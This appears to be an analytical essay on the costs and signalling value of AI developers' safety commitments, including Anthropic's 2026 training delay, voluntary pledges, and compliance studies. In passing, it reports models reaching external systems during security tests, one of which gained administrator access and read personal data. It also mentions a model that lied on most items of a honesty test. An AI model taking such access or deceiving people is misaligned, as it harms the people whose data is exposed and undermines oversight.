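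The cost of holding back releases is harder to estimate because Anthropic has published no figures. Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models, according to a CNN report carried by Scripps News. Under the assumptions above, holding back a model that would have added 5% to sales costs about $65 million in revenue a week.

### Lost lead and diverted staff

Amodei argues that the delay was a real sacrifice because it reduced Anthropic's lead, rather than its sales. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. If Anthropic leads its nearest rival by three months, a six-week delay uses up about half of that lead. His argument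 is stronger because progress has sped up. METR, whose researchers reviewed Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so six weeks would now be worth about as much progress as twelve weeks were then.

Tech Trenches replies that the products kept shipping. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before the shares began trading. Apart from the hold on some newer models, the only delay was to a training run that customers could not see. This is good reason to think that Anthropic lost little revenue in the autumn of 2026. But it doesn't show what the delay will cost, because a model that had not begun pretraining in November could not have earned anything that quarter.

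The critics have a stronger point about how much a training delay slows a company. Anthropic's smaller research projects continued while it waited. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate how much the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities. The median estimate was two to three days, although Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect. If the new product also launched only three days late, the middle estimate of lost revenue would fall from $1.6 billion to about $0.1 billion.

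The 14-day wait drew less attention but may reduce the developer's lead more. In Lifland's forecast, keeping the wait throughout the period in which AI accelerates its own development would delay a company by about two weeks in automating AI research, and by about four weeks in reaching systems able to do nearly all white-collar work. These are medians of very wide distributions. Anthropic has described the wait as an experiment, so it could end before it causes much delay.

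Any loss of the company's lead over competitors is the most uncertain item in the estimate and possibly the largest. The share sale valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. If the delay hurt the company's chances of staying at the front enough to cut its value by 1%, the loss would be $15 billion, twice the highest estimate of lost sales. Adding lost sales to a figure like that would count them twice, because investors' valuation already includes expected sales.

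The staff moves look cheap by comparison. If Anthropic moved 150 people who each cost it $2 million a year, which is a guess, their pay comes to $300 million a year, or about $35 million over six weeks. The company gave up more than that if they were among its best model builders, but the resulting slowdown in model building is part of the lost lead, so an outsider should count it only once.

### Gains that needed nobody's trust

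Some of the work that Anthropic did during the delay would have been worth doing even if nobody outside the company had known about it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A thief who copied the weights of a leading model could give a rival the result of a very expensive training run, so the more likely a theft was, the more the delay saved Anthropic.

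Better alignment also has commercial value. A model that ignores instructions loses customers, and Tech Trenches describes going back to an older Claude model for that reason. Better alignment may also prevent lawsuits. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had reached external computer systems during security tests, and that one had gained administrator access and read an individual's personal data. A company with that history has a financial reason to improve its monitoring, whatever it thinks about the long-term dangers of AI.

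The delay may also have eased a shortage of computing power. Anthropic expected to receive the last of its SpaceXAI capacity in December 2026, so a training run starting in January could use more computing power than one starting in November. Waiting also left more capacity to serve customers in the meantime. If the delay freed computing power equal to a tenth of the full SpaceXAI contract, that computing power would be worth about $0.4 billion over six weeks.

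No report on the delay attributes it to a shortage. Tech Trenches, which is critical of the company, accepts that the delay happened, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But the saving counts whatever the motive was, because a developer that sincerely wanted better security still gave up little by waiting if its computers were late.

In the middle case, adding staff costs to lost profit of $0.2 billion to $1.6 billion and subtracting $0.4 billion for computing power gives a result between a gain of $0.2 billion and a loss of $1.2 billion. In the high case, the loss is up to $6.6 billion. These totals exclude the held releases, the change in lead, and the value of avoiding theft and lawsuits. The change in lead could push the cost well above the range, and avoiding a serious theft could push it below zero.

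### What the share price can show

The gains from trust, such as the help with recruiting that Amodei describes in his essay, go into step 4. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down about it, and says other companies then become much more interested in the practice. He adds that customers sometimes respond to such practices as recruits do. Thezvi suspects that some candidates mention these practices because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would exaggerate how much the practices matter to recruitment.

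Investors may also reward trust, and the most obvious possible evidence is the rise in Anthropic's share price on 30 November. Anthropic was valued at $1.5 trillion at the offer price of $83, so it has about 18 billion shares, and the $14.57 rise added roughly $260 billion to its value. Observers could conclude that the delay cost nothing, that investors rewarded trustworthiness, or that something else caused the rise.

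The share price is weak evidence for Tech Trenches' tentative view that the six-week delay cost nothing, or at least that investors did not see it as a cost. Investors had known of the delay for five weeks when the essay appeared, and had bought shares at $83, above the original range of $70 to $78, after reading about it. Most of any loss they expected should therefore already have been in the price. The price also moves too much to reveal a cost of this size. Even a loss of $7 billion would come to about 39 cents a share, whereas in their first five days of trading the shares had fallen from an opening price of $111.50 to a low of $73.85.

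The timing of the rise supports the view that investors rewarded trust. Nolan reports that the shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened, after the announcement. Investors also learned more from the essay than they had from the prospectus. In thezvi's reading, the prospectus had played down Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety and had treated slowing down as something for the whole industry to do together. An investor who wanted a more careful company would therefore have learned something new on 30 November. But so would an investor who took the delay to mean that Anthropic felt far enough ahead to wait, and that investor would have bought for reasons unrelated to trust.

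If trust drove the rise, the delay is weaker evidence that Anthropic is committed. Three per cent of the $260 billion rise is nearly $8 billion, more than the highest estimate of lost sales. An opportunistic developer that expected trust to produce even that much of the rise would have announced the same delay. When Anthropic made the decision, in or before October, it could not have known how large the rise would be, but it knew it was about to sell shares to investors who would judge its character. The rise makes future fundraising cheaper and enriches the staff and founders who hold shares, but it does not put cash in the company's account.

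There were other reasons for the shares to rise that day. The index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading on 30 November, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* had reported after the debut. Funds that track an index have to buy the shares it adds. The bank Berenberg estimated that purchases by index funds of all kinds could exceed $19 billion in Anthropic's first month, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes*. Traders who expect that demand can buy earlier in the day, so it may partly explain even the rise at the open.

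Index buying doesn't guarantee a rise, though. The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026) reports that SpaceX shares fell nearly 7% on the day they joined the Nasdaq 100 in July. There were also other influences on Anthropic's shares. They were already recovering, and closed on the Friday before the essay 24% above the previous Wednesday's low. Over the weekend, rumours spread that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, which the company had not confirmed. Three days after the essay, on the day Nasdaq announced that they would join the Nasdaq 100, the shares rose another 8.3% to $121.04, according to the German report *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026). Large daily moves were normal for this stock, with or without safety news.

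To value an announcement from share prices, economists compare the day's return with the return they would have expected without it. They normally estimate the expected return from months of earlier trading, and they look for announcements that surprise the market on a day with no other important news. Anthropic had traded on only six earlier days, the main item was already public, and the index change came on the same day, so there is no reliable way to divide the 15.9% between trust and everything else.

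A share price reflects what shareholders expect to earn, so even a clean result would have measured only the reward for being believed minus the net cost, mR − x in the model, and this estimate needs the two separately. It would also have left out b, except to the extent that shareholders care about safety for its own sake. The rise does make it unlikely that investors thought the measures would ruin the company, because index buying could have hidden a loss of half a per cent but probably not a loss of a fifth.

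### When slowing down makes rivals slow down

The estimate of lost lead assumed that rivals kept the same speed. A 2026 working paper by the political economists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn relaxes that assumption. In their model, as described in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, several firms race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Being first is worth a great deal, but an unsafe system could cause a catastrophe that harms every firm.

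As more firms enter the race, each spends a larger share of its resources on speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. A firm may keep racing even when it expects the technology to do more harm than good, because staying out would give up the chance to win without protecting it from a disaster caused by someone else. If one firm credibly commits to going more slowly and spending more on safety, the others have less reason to hurry, so they slow down too. Every firm can end up better off, including the one that made the commitment.

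In this model, even a developer that cares only about its own returns can gain from slowing down, which reduces x, the net cost of keeping the promise. Suppose a delay costs a developer 75 in lost lead, and rivals who slow down in response give back 50. The net cost is then 25. With the earlier figures of 100 for the reward and even odds that the developer is committed, every opportunist would keep the promise too, compared with one in three at a cost of 75.

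If a contract or law forces the developer to go slowly, rivals can respond without judging its motives. The gain then belongs in step 3, because it is available to committed and opportunistic developers alike. If rivals slow down only because they believe the developer is sincere, the gain belongs in step 4, as part of the reward for being believed. Anthropic decides for itself when its delay ends, so any response by its rivals would have to rest mostly on trust.

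The model also applies to the essay's call for legislation. Amodei wants the law to make frontier developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, several times longer than the wait Anthropic is trying out on its own. Bueno de Mesquita says that outsiders need not see calls for industry-wide rules as purely public-minded restraint, since common limits relieve a firm of the pressure to cut safety to keep up. Tech Trenches suspects that these rules would favor a company fresh from an $81 billion share sale, which can bear the costs of testing and waiting more easily than a smaller lab trying to catch up. Either way, a leading developer may give up less than it appears to by supporting such a law.

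The Chicago result is theoretical and depends heavily on its assumptions about the prize and the danger. It shows that a firm can profit from slowing down, but not that any AI company has done so. OpenAI published a call for limits on superintelligence on the same day as Amodei's essay, but according to Tech Trenches the call set no threshold, timetable or means of enforcement. Without a sign that a rival slowed down because Anthropic did, an outsider has little reason to lower their estimate of what the November delay cost.

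## Commitments that almost any developer would keep

Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's delay cost it billions of dollars or nothing, but the cost of most safety promises is easier to estimate because it is very small for a large developer. In the model, an opportunist always keeps a promise whose net cost is below pR, the reward it would get from outsiders who had learned nothing new about it. Four common promises probably have net costs below pR: signing a joint pledge, publishing a safety framework, issuing a report with each new model, and running safety tests whose results don't require the company to act.

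### What an opportunist would pay and gain

A developer gives up almost nothing when it signs a safety pledge, however demanding the text is. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the pledge that companies signed in Seoul "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, and could do so after signing. Signing also gave a company a place beside governments and the leading developers, and saved it from explaining its absence.

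Publishing a framework takes staff time. If ten people worked on one for a year, and each cost the $2 million guessed earlier for Anthropic's staff, the total would be $20 million, or about two and a half hours of Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026. The developer also takes on some legal risk, because California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

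But a developer without a framework stands out more each year. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, explains that courts often judge negligence by what similar companies do. Once most developers publish frameworks, a developer without one has a weaker defence if its model causes harm, so an opportunist has more reason to publish as the practice spreads.

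OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 all released new or updated safety documents at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. They may have done so only because governments were watching, as opportunistic companies would when a promise is easy to keep. Wildeford, writing from the summit, took the releases as a sign that the industry was serious about its commitments.

A model report describes what a new model can do, how the developer tested it and what risks it found. Buyers want much of this information, so even an opportunistic developer would publish a report for commercial reasons. Including unflattering results is the part that could hurt the developer, since a rival or a plaintiff's lawyer could quote a failed test.

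Non-binding tests cost a developer little if they don't delay the product. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that set up voluntary government testing of frontier models before release. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the law firm Skadden advises developers to consider allowing up to 30 days for government access. Under the low and middle assumptions used earlier for Anthropic, a 30-day delay would cost $0.3 billion to $1.1 billion in revenue. If the government tests the model while the company is still running its own tests, the delay and its cost could be close to zero.

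The order also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance for new models, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). A developer could therefore hand over its model, learn that the government was alarmed, and still release it on schedule. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the White House had finished its framework for these reviews by 1 August but would not say whether it would publish it. If the terms stay private, outsiders can't tell what a participating developer has agreed to do.

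### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of compliance. The team scored the 16 companies that signed eight commitments between July 2023 and July 2024. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, each taken word for word from the text, and looked for evidence in what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-item pairs. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole team settled the rest.

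The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%. Scores on individual items show which promises separated the companies.

| Item | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reporting what the model can do | 16 |
| Belonging to a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
| Reporting uses the model is unsuitable for | 15 |
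| Sharing safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Testing for every kind of risk the commitments list | 2 |
| Sharing non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Giving trust and safety teams real authority or resources | 2 |
| Running a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Helping citizens understand the technology | 0 |

The first two rows are clear examples of pooling. Wang and colleagues attribute capability reporting to market forces, since companies want customers to know what their models can do. Every company met the forum item by joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Neither act should change anyone's opinion of these companies.

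The rarer items required more of the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the institute direct access to their models, and only Anthropic described an insider-risk programme. These are better evidence of trustworthiness than a list of capabilities, though both companies also had a commercial interest in good relations with the government and in protecting their models from theft.

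Some of the variation in scores has nothing to do with commitment. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated audio and images, mainly because half of them made no such models and passed by default. The eight that did averaged 84%. On protecting model weights, the average was 22.9% in the paper's detailed results, though its abstract gives 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Several of the eleven built few models of their own. Two others, Meta and Stability AI, were releasing weights publicly, so theft was less of a threat to their business. A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence of protection. The companies had promised to protect their weights but had not promised to describe how, and a careful company might stay quiet to avoid helping thieves.

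The scores also vary with the companies' size and place in the industry. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, averaged 74%, while the other ten averaged 41%. The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the highest scorers may be the companies that had to change least, and they may have given up almost nothing. The paper recommends that companies disclose what they did differently because of a commitment, which would give outsiders the baseline they lack.

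Vague wording adds to the problem. The companies promised to protect children, for example, without saying how. Meta earned that point by partnering with child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms hides some child abuse from detection. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even when a company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Their scores are therefore generous on the vague items and may be harsh on the secret ones.

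### Frameworks and reports since 2025

Publishing a framework has become common but not universal. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced one by November 2025, more than half of them that year. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* found that eight of the twenty Seoul signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not kept their promise to publish. METR's list had put that number at six by the end of the year.

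The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the latest comparison across companies, grades nine developers on 37 indicators. Seven experts graded evidence available up to 3 June 2026. The table sets the overall grades beside four acts that require little of a developer: signing the Seoul pledge, publishing a framework, signing the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and answering a G7 questionnaire on safety practices, which the OECD, an intergovernmental body, publishes in full.

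| Company | Grade | Signed in Seoul | Published a framework | Signed EU code | Answered G7 questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | Yes | Yes | Declined | No |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | D− | Yes | No | No stance | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | No | No | No stance | No |
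| xAI | F | Yes | Yes | Safety chapter only | No |
| DeepSeek | F | No | No | No stance | No |
| Mistral | F | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Signing the Seoul commitments is very weak evidence that a developer is trustworthy, since the signatories include the best and worst developers in the index. Mistral signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU code, published no framework and came last. Meta declined to sign the EU code and came fourth. Refusing to sign isn't strong evidence against a developer either, because a company that means to keep its word has reason to reject terms it doesn't expect to meet, while an opportunist can sign them and decide later whether to comply.

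Signing the EU code also adds little burden for a reason the grades don't reflect. The code isn't binding in itself, but it gives a company a way to show that it meets duties the EU's AI Act already imposes. A developer that sells in Europe would bear much of the burden without signing.

Publishing a safety framework tracks the grades somewhat better, since the top four companies all have one and four of the bottom five don't. But the five companies with frameworks are all American or American-owned, and the other four are Chinese or French and answer to different governments. The index attributes Z.ai's rating largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the company's own leadership. The panel also graded the frameworks directly and counted participation in the G7 scheme, so some of the agreement between the grades and these easy steps is built in.

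Knowing that a developer has a safety framework tells you little about what is in it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, some adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which may be natural in so young a field, according to the paper. Many commitments were also too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them. An opportunistic developer can appear to keep such a promise with almost no sacrifice, because nobody can identify a breach.

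Model reports show a similar pattern. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of unannounced changes to frameworks, cites a survey of 32,111 model cards, the standard short form of such a report. The survey found that developers fill them in very unevenly. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), developers' transparency fell in 2025 after rising the year before, and frontier developers rarely report results on benchmarks for responsible AI. OpenAI ranked first in the White House study but got no credit there for reporting its model's limitations. Publishing benchmark results and limitations hurts a developer more if its model behaves badly, so a full report is better evidence of trustworthiness than the mere existence of a report.

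### Three lapses and what might explain them

Outsiders can learn more from a broken promise that was easy to keep than from years of compliance, unless the breach was an accident. Gallagher describes cases at several developers, writing for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks changes to and violations of AI companies' safety policies.

xAI published a first draft of its framework in February 2025, consisting largely of placeholders. The fuller version came in August, six months after the deadline the company had accepted in Seoul. It barred xAI from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models say things they have reason to believe are false. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company argued that the limit didn't apply to a model meant for coding. Its later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%.

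On 12 February 2026, Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, up from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update materially increases performance. When asked about evaluations for this update, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report. Gallagher infers that the updated mode had already been running on the new model. If so, the public used that model for seven days before Google published a safety report on it.

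OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex the same month and classed it as highly capable in cybersecurity. Gallagher read OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment for such a model. OpenAI conceded in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, both concluded that the wording was clear.

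A company may fail on a cheap item because it is careless, short of staff or indifferent, and outsiders should expect different conduct in each case:

- A careless company makes scattered mistakes, including some against its own interest, and corrects them when someone points them out. This says little about expensive decisions, which get more of senior managers' attention.
- A company short of staff misses the laborious items, mostly around busy launches. That does matter for expensive promises, because a developer with too few testers may not notice when a model reaches the point at which it promised to stop.
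- An indifferent company has lapses that favour its products, and it defends them instead of correcting them. It will probably break expensive promises too.

xAI's late framework could be a staffing problem, since the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team. The release of Grok Code Fast 1 is harder to excuse. By then xAI had written the rule and the model had a score, so extra staff wouldn't have changed the outcome. Google's week-long gap might be carelessness, but its spokesperson's changing answers make that less likely. The OpenAI case doesn't look like an oversight, because the company's own report discussed the problem. It suggests a developer that reads its promises narrowly when a broad reading would hold up a launch. That is useful to know when judging any larger promise that leaves the developer room to interpret it.

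All three lapses let a product ship sooner, which seems to suggest indifference to safety. But the Midas Project looks for violations, so it will seldom record a company that tested more than it had promised or waited longer than it needed to. Its cases therefore show how companies break promises that are easy to keep, but not how often. Outsiders should also be less forgiving of lapses by large companies. Google can hire enough people to publish a report on time, while a start-up with fifty employees might miss the same deadline even if it cares more about safety.

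### What happened in the chemical industry

The chemical industry allows a comparison that nobody can yet make for AI developers, between companies' pledges and the harm they cause. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later, the American industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, safety and dealings with neighbours, which its members had to accept. For more than a decade, the programme had no compulsory outside audits or explicit penalties. Over the same period, federal law required factories to report the toxic chemicals they released each year.

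In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used those reports to study several thousand plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared them with what they would expect from a plant of the same size and line of business. Firms whose plants were dirtier than their peers' were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members.

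The first finding doesn't prove that dirty firms joined to hide. The association's existing members had to accept the codes or leave, so the programme partly inherited its membership, which included many large companies with well-known names to protect. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, 2013) followed plants from 1988 to 2001 and accounted for firms having chosen to take part. It estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of progress.

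In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), the same two economists estimated that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of roughly 69%. One plausible reason the programme did better on accidents than on pollution is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms people outside the plant. If so, firms carried out the parts of the programme that paid for themselves. AI developers may likewise be good at keeping cheap promises that protect their products and bad at keeping those that protect everyone else, even when the same pledge contains both.

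The best-known audited scheme is ISO 14001, an international standard for managing a company's environmental impact. An outside auditor must certify each site and recheck it periodically, but the auditor examines the management system rather than how much the site pollutes. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining improved their compliance with government regulations. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), they studied more than 3,000 major sources of air pollution and found that certified sites cut emissions more than uncertified ones. The result held after they accounted for each site's earlier emissions and for the possibility that cleaner sites were more likely to seek certification.

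These studies mainly test whether membership changes conduct, but an outsider judging AI developers also wants to know which firms join. Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade-association programmes in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003). Responsible Care attracted the more polluting firms, but a forestry programme that could expel members for misconduct attracted the cleaner ones. The signalling model predicts this, because the threat of expulsion is a stronger deterrent to firms that expect to break the rules. With only four programmes, though, the forestry result could reflect something else about that industry.

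### The accord of 29 September 2026

President Trump and the heads or founders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The agreement is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended access to computer systems, appoint an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this.

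Any developer would also have signed the "Super Intelligence" safety accord. The Future of Life Institute grades five of the six companies that signed, and their grades range from C+ for Anthropic to F for xAI. The companies stood to gain considerably from signing. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, the accord aims to give customers and the public more confidence in AI systems, and it leaves open the possibility that governments will later write its measures into law. Bills before Congress would let a regulator block dangerous models, so companies had good reason to support a version they could administer themselves.

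The audit is the part of the accord most likely to separate the signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and said they would "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. Companies of this size can meet these dates at little cost. Anthropic's framework already included commitments to third-party audits, so its extra cost may be close to zero. Missing a date would be more informative than meeting one, though a board committee could meet late without breaking a promise, since the companies only said they would "aim" for that date.

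Each company can largely set the terms of its own audit, and the results will depend on those terms. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Kumari, in *US AI accord*. ISO 14001 auditors at least all work to the same written standard. Under the accord, an opportunist could choose a lenient auditor and a narrow set of questions, then report that it had passed. A developer that let its auditor publish an unfavourable finding, or delay a release because of one, would be accepting a burden that the accord does not impose.

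## Withheld releases and paused training

Holding back a finished model or stopping work on the next one can cost a large developer months of sales, unlike hiring an auditor. Developers made several such decisions between 2019 and late 2026, though an opportunist might have made some of them for ordinary business reasons. To judge each case, an outsider needs to know whether an earlier promise required the decision, what the developer lost, why an opportunist might have done the same, and what the developer did next.

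An earlier promise can make restraint weaker evidence of commitment, because even an opportunist is more likely to hold back when breaking its word would hurt its reputation. A developer that promised nothing has less reason to hold back, but it can wait until restraint requires little sacrifice and then advertise it.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of writing in plausible English for several paragraphs. It published only a small version, and said people might use the full one to produce fake news, spam and impersonations in bulk. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

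OpenAI had made no promise that required this. In its 2018 charter, it said only that it expected safety concerns to reduce its publishing in future. It also lost almost nothing by waiting, because it was a research lab with no product for sale. In August two computer science graduates published their own copy of the full model. They estimated that the computing cost about $50,000.

Romero (2026), in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, leans towards thinking that OpenAI was genuinely worried about GPT-2 in 2019, since this type of model was new and had already shown unexpected abilities. thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, calls the concern reasonable for its time, although GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, sees the 2019 announcement as the start of a publicity routine that some of the people behind it, including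 Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, later repeated at Anthropic.

Outsiders don't need to settle the dispute over OpenAI's motive, because a worried lab with nothing to sell and a lab that wanted headlines would both have withheld the model. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, so the decision is weak evidence of trustworthiness even if OpenAI was sincere.

### The first Claude in 2022

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, though it had not publicly promised to delay the release. It launched Claude in March 2023, three and a half months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, published six days before the launch, Anthropic said that it had not wanted to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that it began deploying Claude once the gap between it and publicly available models had narrowed.

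*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a study from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called Anthropic's delay a costly signal. It argued that Anthropic had given up possible revenue by letting a rival release first, and had shown that it would avoid the hurried corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release seemed to set off elsewhere. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the study, was praising a competitor, since she sat on OpenAI's board at the time.

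Almost nobody in the summer of 2022 foresaw how much Anthropic might lose by waiting. Analysts later estimated that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and Anthropic might have had that market to itself. CSET warns in the same study that signals can be costly by accident, and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. Suppose Anthropic saw a 1 in 25 chance of a success worth 1,000, in the units of the earlier model, and otherwise expected to earn nothing. Its expected loss was then only 40, a loss that every opportunist in that model accepts.

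A better argument for counting the delay in Anthropic's favour is that the company didn't announce it at the time. Customers and officials couldn't reward restraint they hadn't heard about, so an opportunist would have had no reason to delay for their sake. It might still have done so if it planned to disclose the delay later, or if it wanted to impress the few people who knew. Anthropic did disclose the delay later, and investors may have been among those who knew. In April 2022 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, who gave heavily to work on AI risk, led a $580 million investment in the company.

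The months after ChatGPT's launch are harder to interpret. By December 2022 the demand for chatbots was obvious, so waiting had become commercially costly. But Anthropic's stated reason for waiting was also disappearing, and it may have needed the time to turn a research model into a product. Overall, the delay is moderate evidence of commitment, mostly because of the months before the launch, when Anthropic had no audience.

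### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not put it on general sale. According to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*, it gave access to roughly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. A public version, Fable 5, followed on 9 June. According to Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, it runs on the same base model, but an older model answers questions that touch on risky areas such as hacking or biology.

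This appears to have been voluntary. In a post on X on 21 October, Amodei listed it among nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, he said that Anthropic first had models of this class in February and, by waiting until June, had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

The length of the hold depends on when Anthropic would otherwise have released Mythos. It couldn't have sold the model on the day training finished, because any developer needs time for testing and launch preparations. If it would have released the model on the day of the announcement, the hold lasted nine weeks. Anthropic's sales averaged about $0.9 billion a week that quarter. Under the earlier assumptions that a new model adds 5%, 20% or 45% to sales, the hold cost $0.4 billion, $1.6 billion or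 $3.6 billion in revenue.

Amodei's claim about the lead needs qualifying, because withholding a model from customers doesn't stop the developer from using it in its own research. Anthropic gave up part of its commercial lead, but probably much less of its technical one. Anthropic did have a lead, according to the figures it published in April. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026) reproduces the comparison, in which Mythos scored 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, against 57.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

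thezvi makes the fullest case that the decision was a real sacrifice. He argues that a public release would have given attackers a way into almost all the world's software, and that Anthropic could in theory have used the exploits itself but refused that power. He admits to taking Anthropic's word for this. His reason is that the largest technology and security companies had agreed to take part, so a bluff would quickly have backfired.

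This is good evidence that the model was dangerous, but the danger would also have given an opportunistic developer a reason to delay the release. If criminals had used a newly released Mythos to break into banks, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits and an angry government. The US Treasury and the Federal Reserve reportedly warned major banks about the model's capabilities soon after the announcement. Anthropic also sells software to banks, so its choice not to attack them is weak evidence that it is trustworthy.

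R&D World suggests that Anthropic was also short of computing power. Three days before the announcement, the company had stopped customers from using their Claude subscriptions with outside agent software, and one of its managers described capacity as something it had to manage. Its chatbot had been available 98.73% of the time over the previous 90 days, with about 27 hours of disruption. If Anthropic couldn't have served Mythos to everyone, it lost less by withholding the model than the figures above imply.

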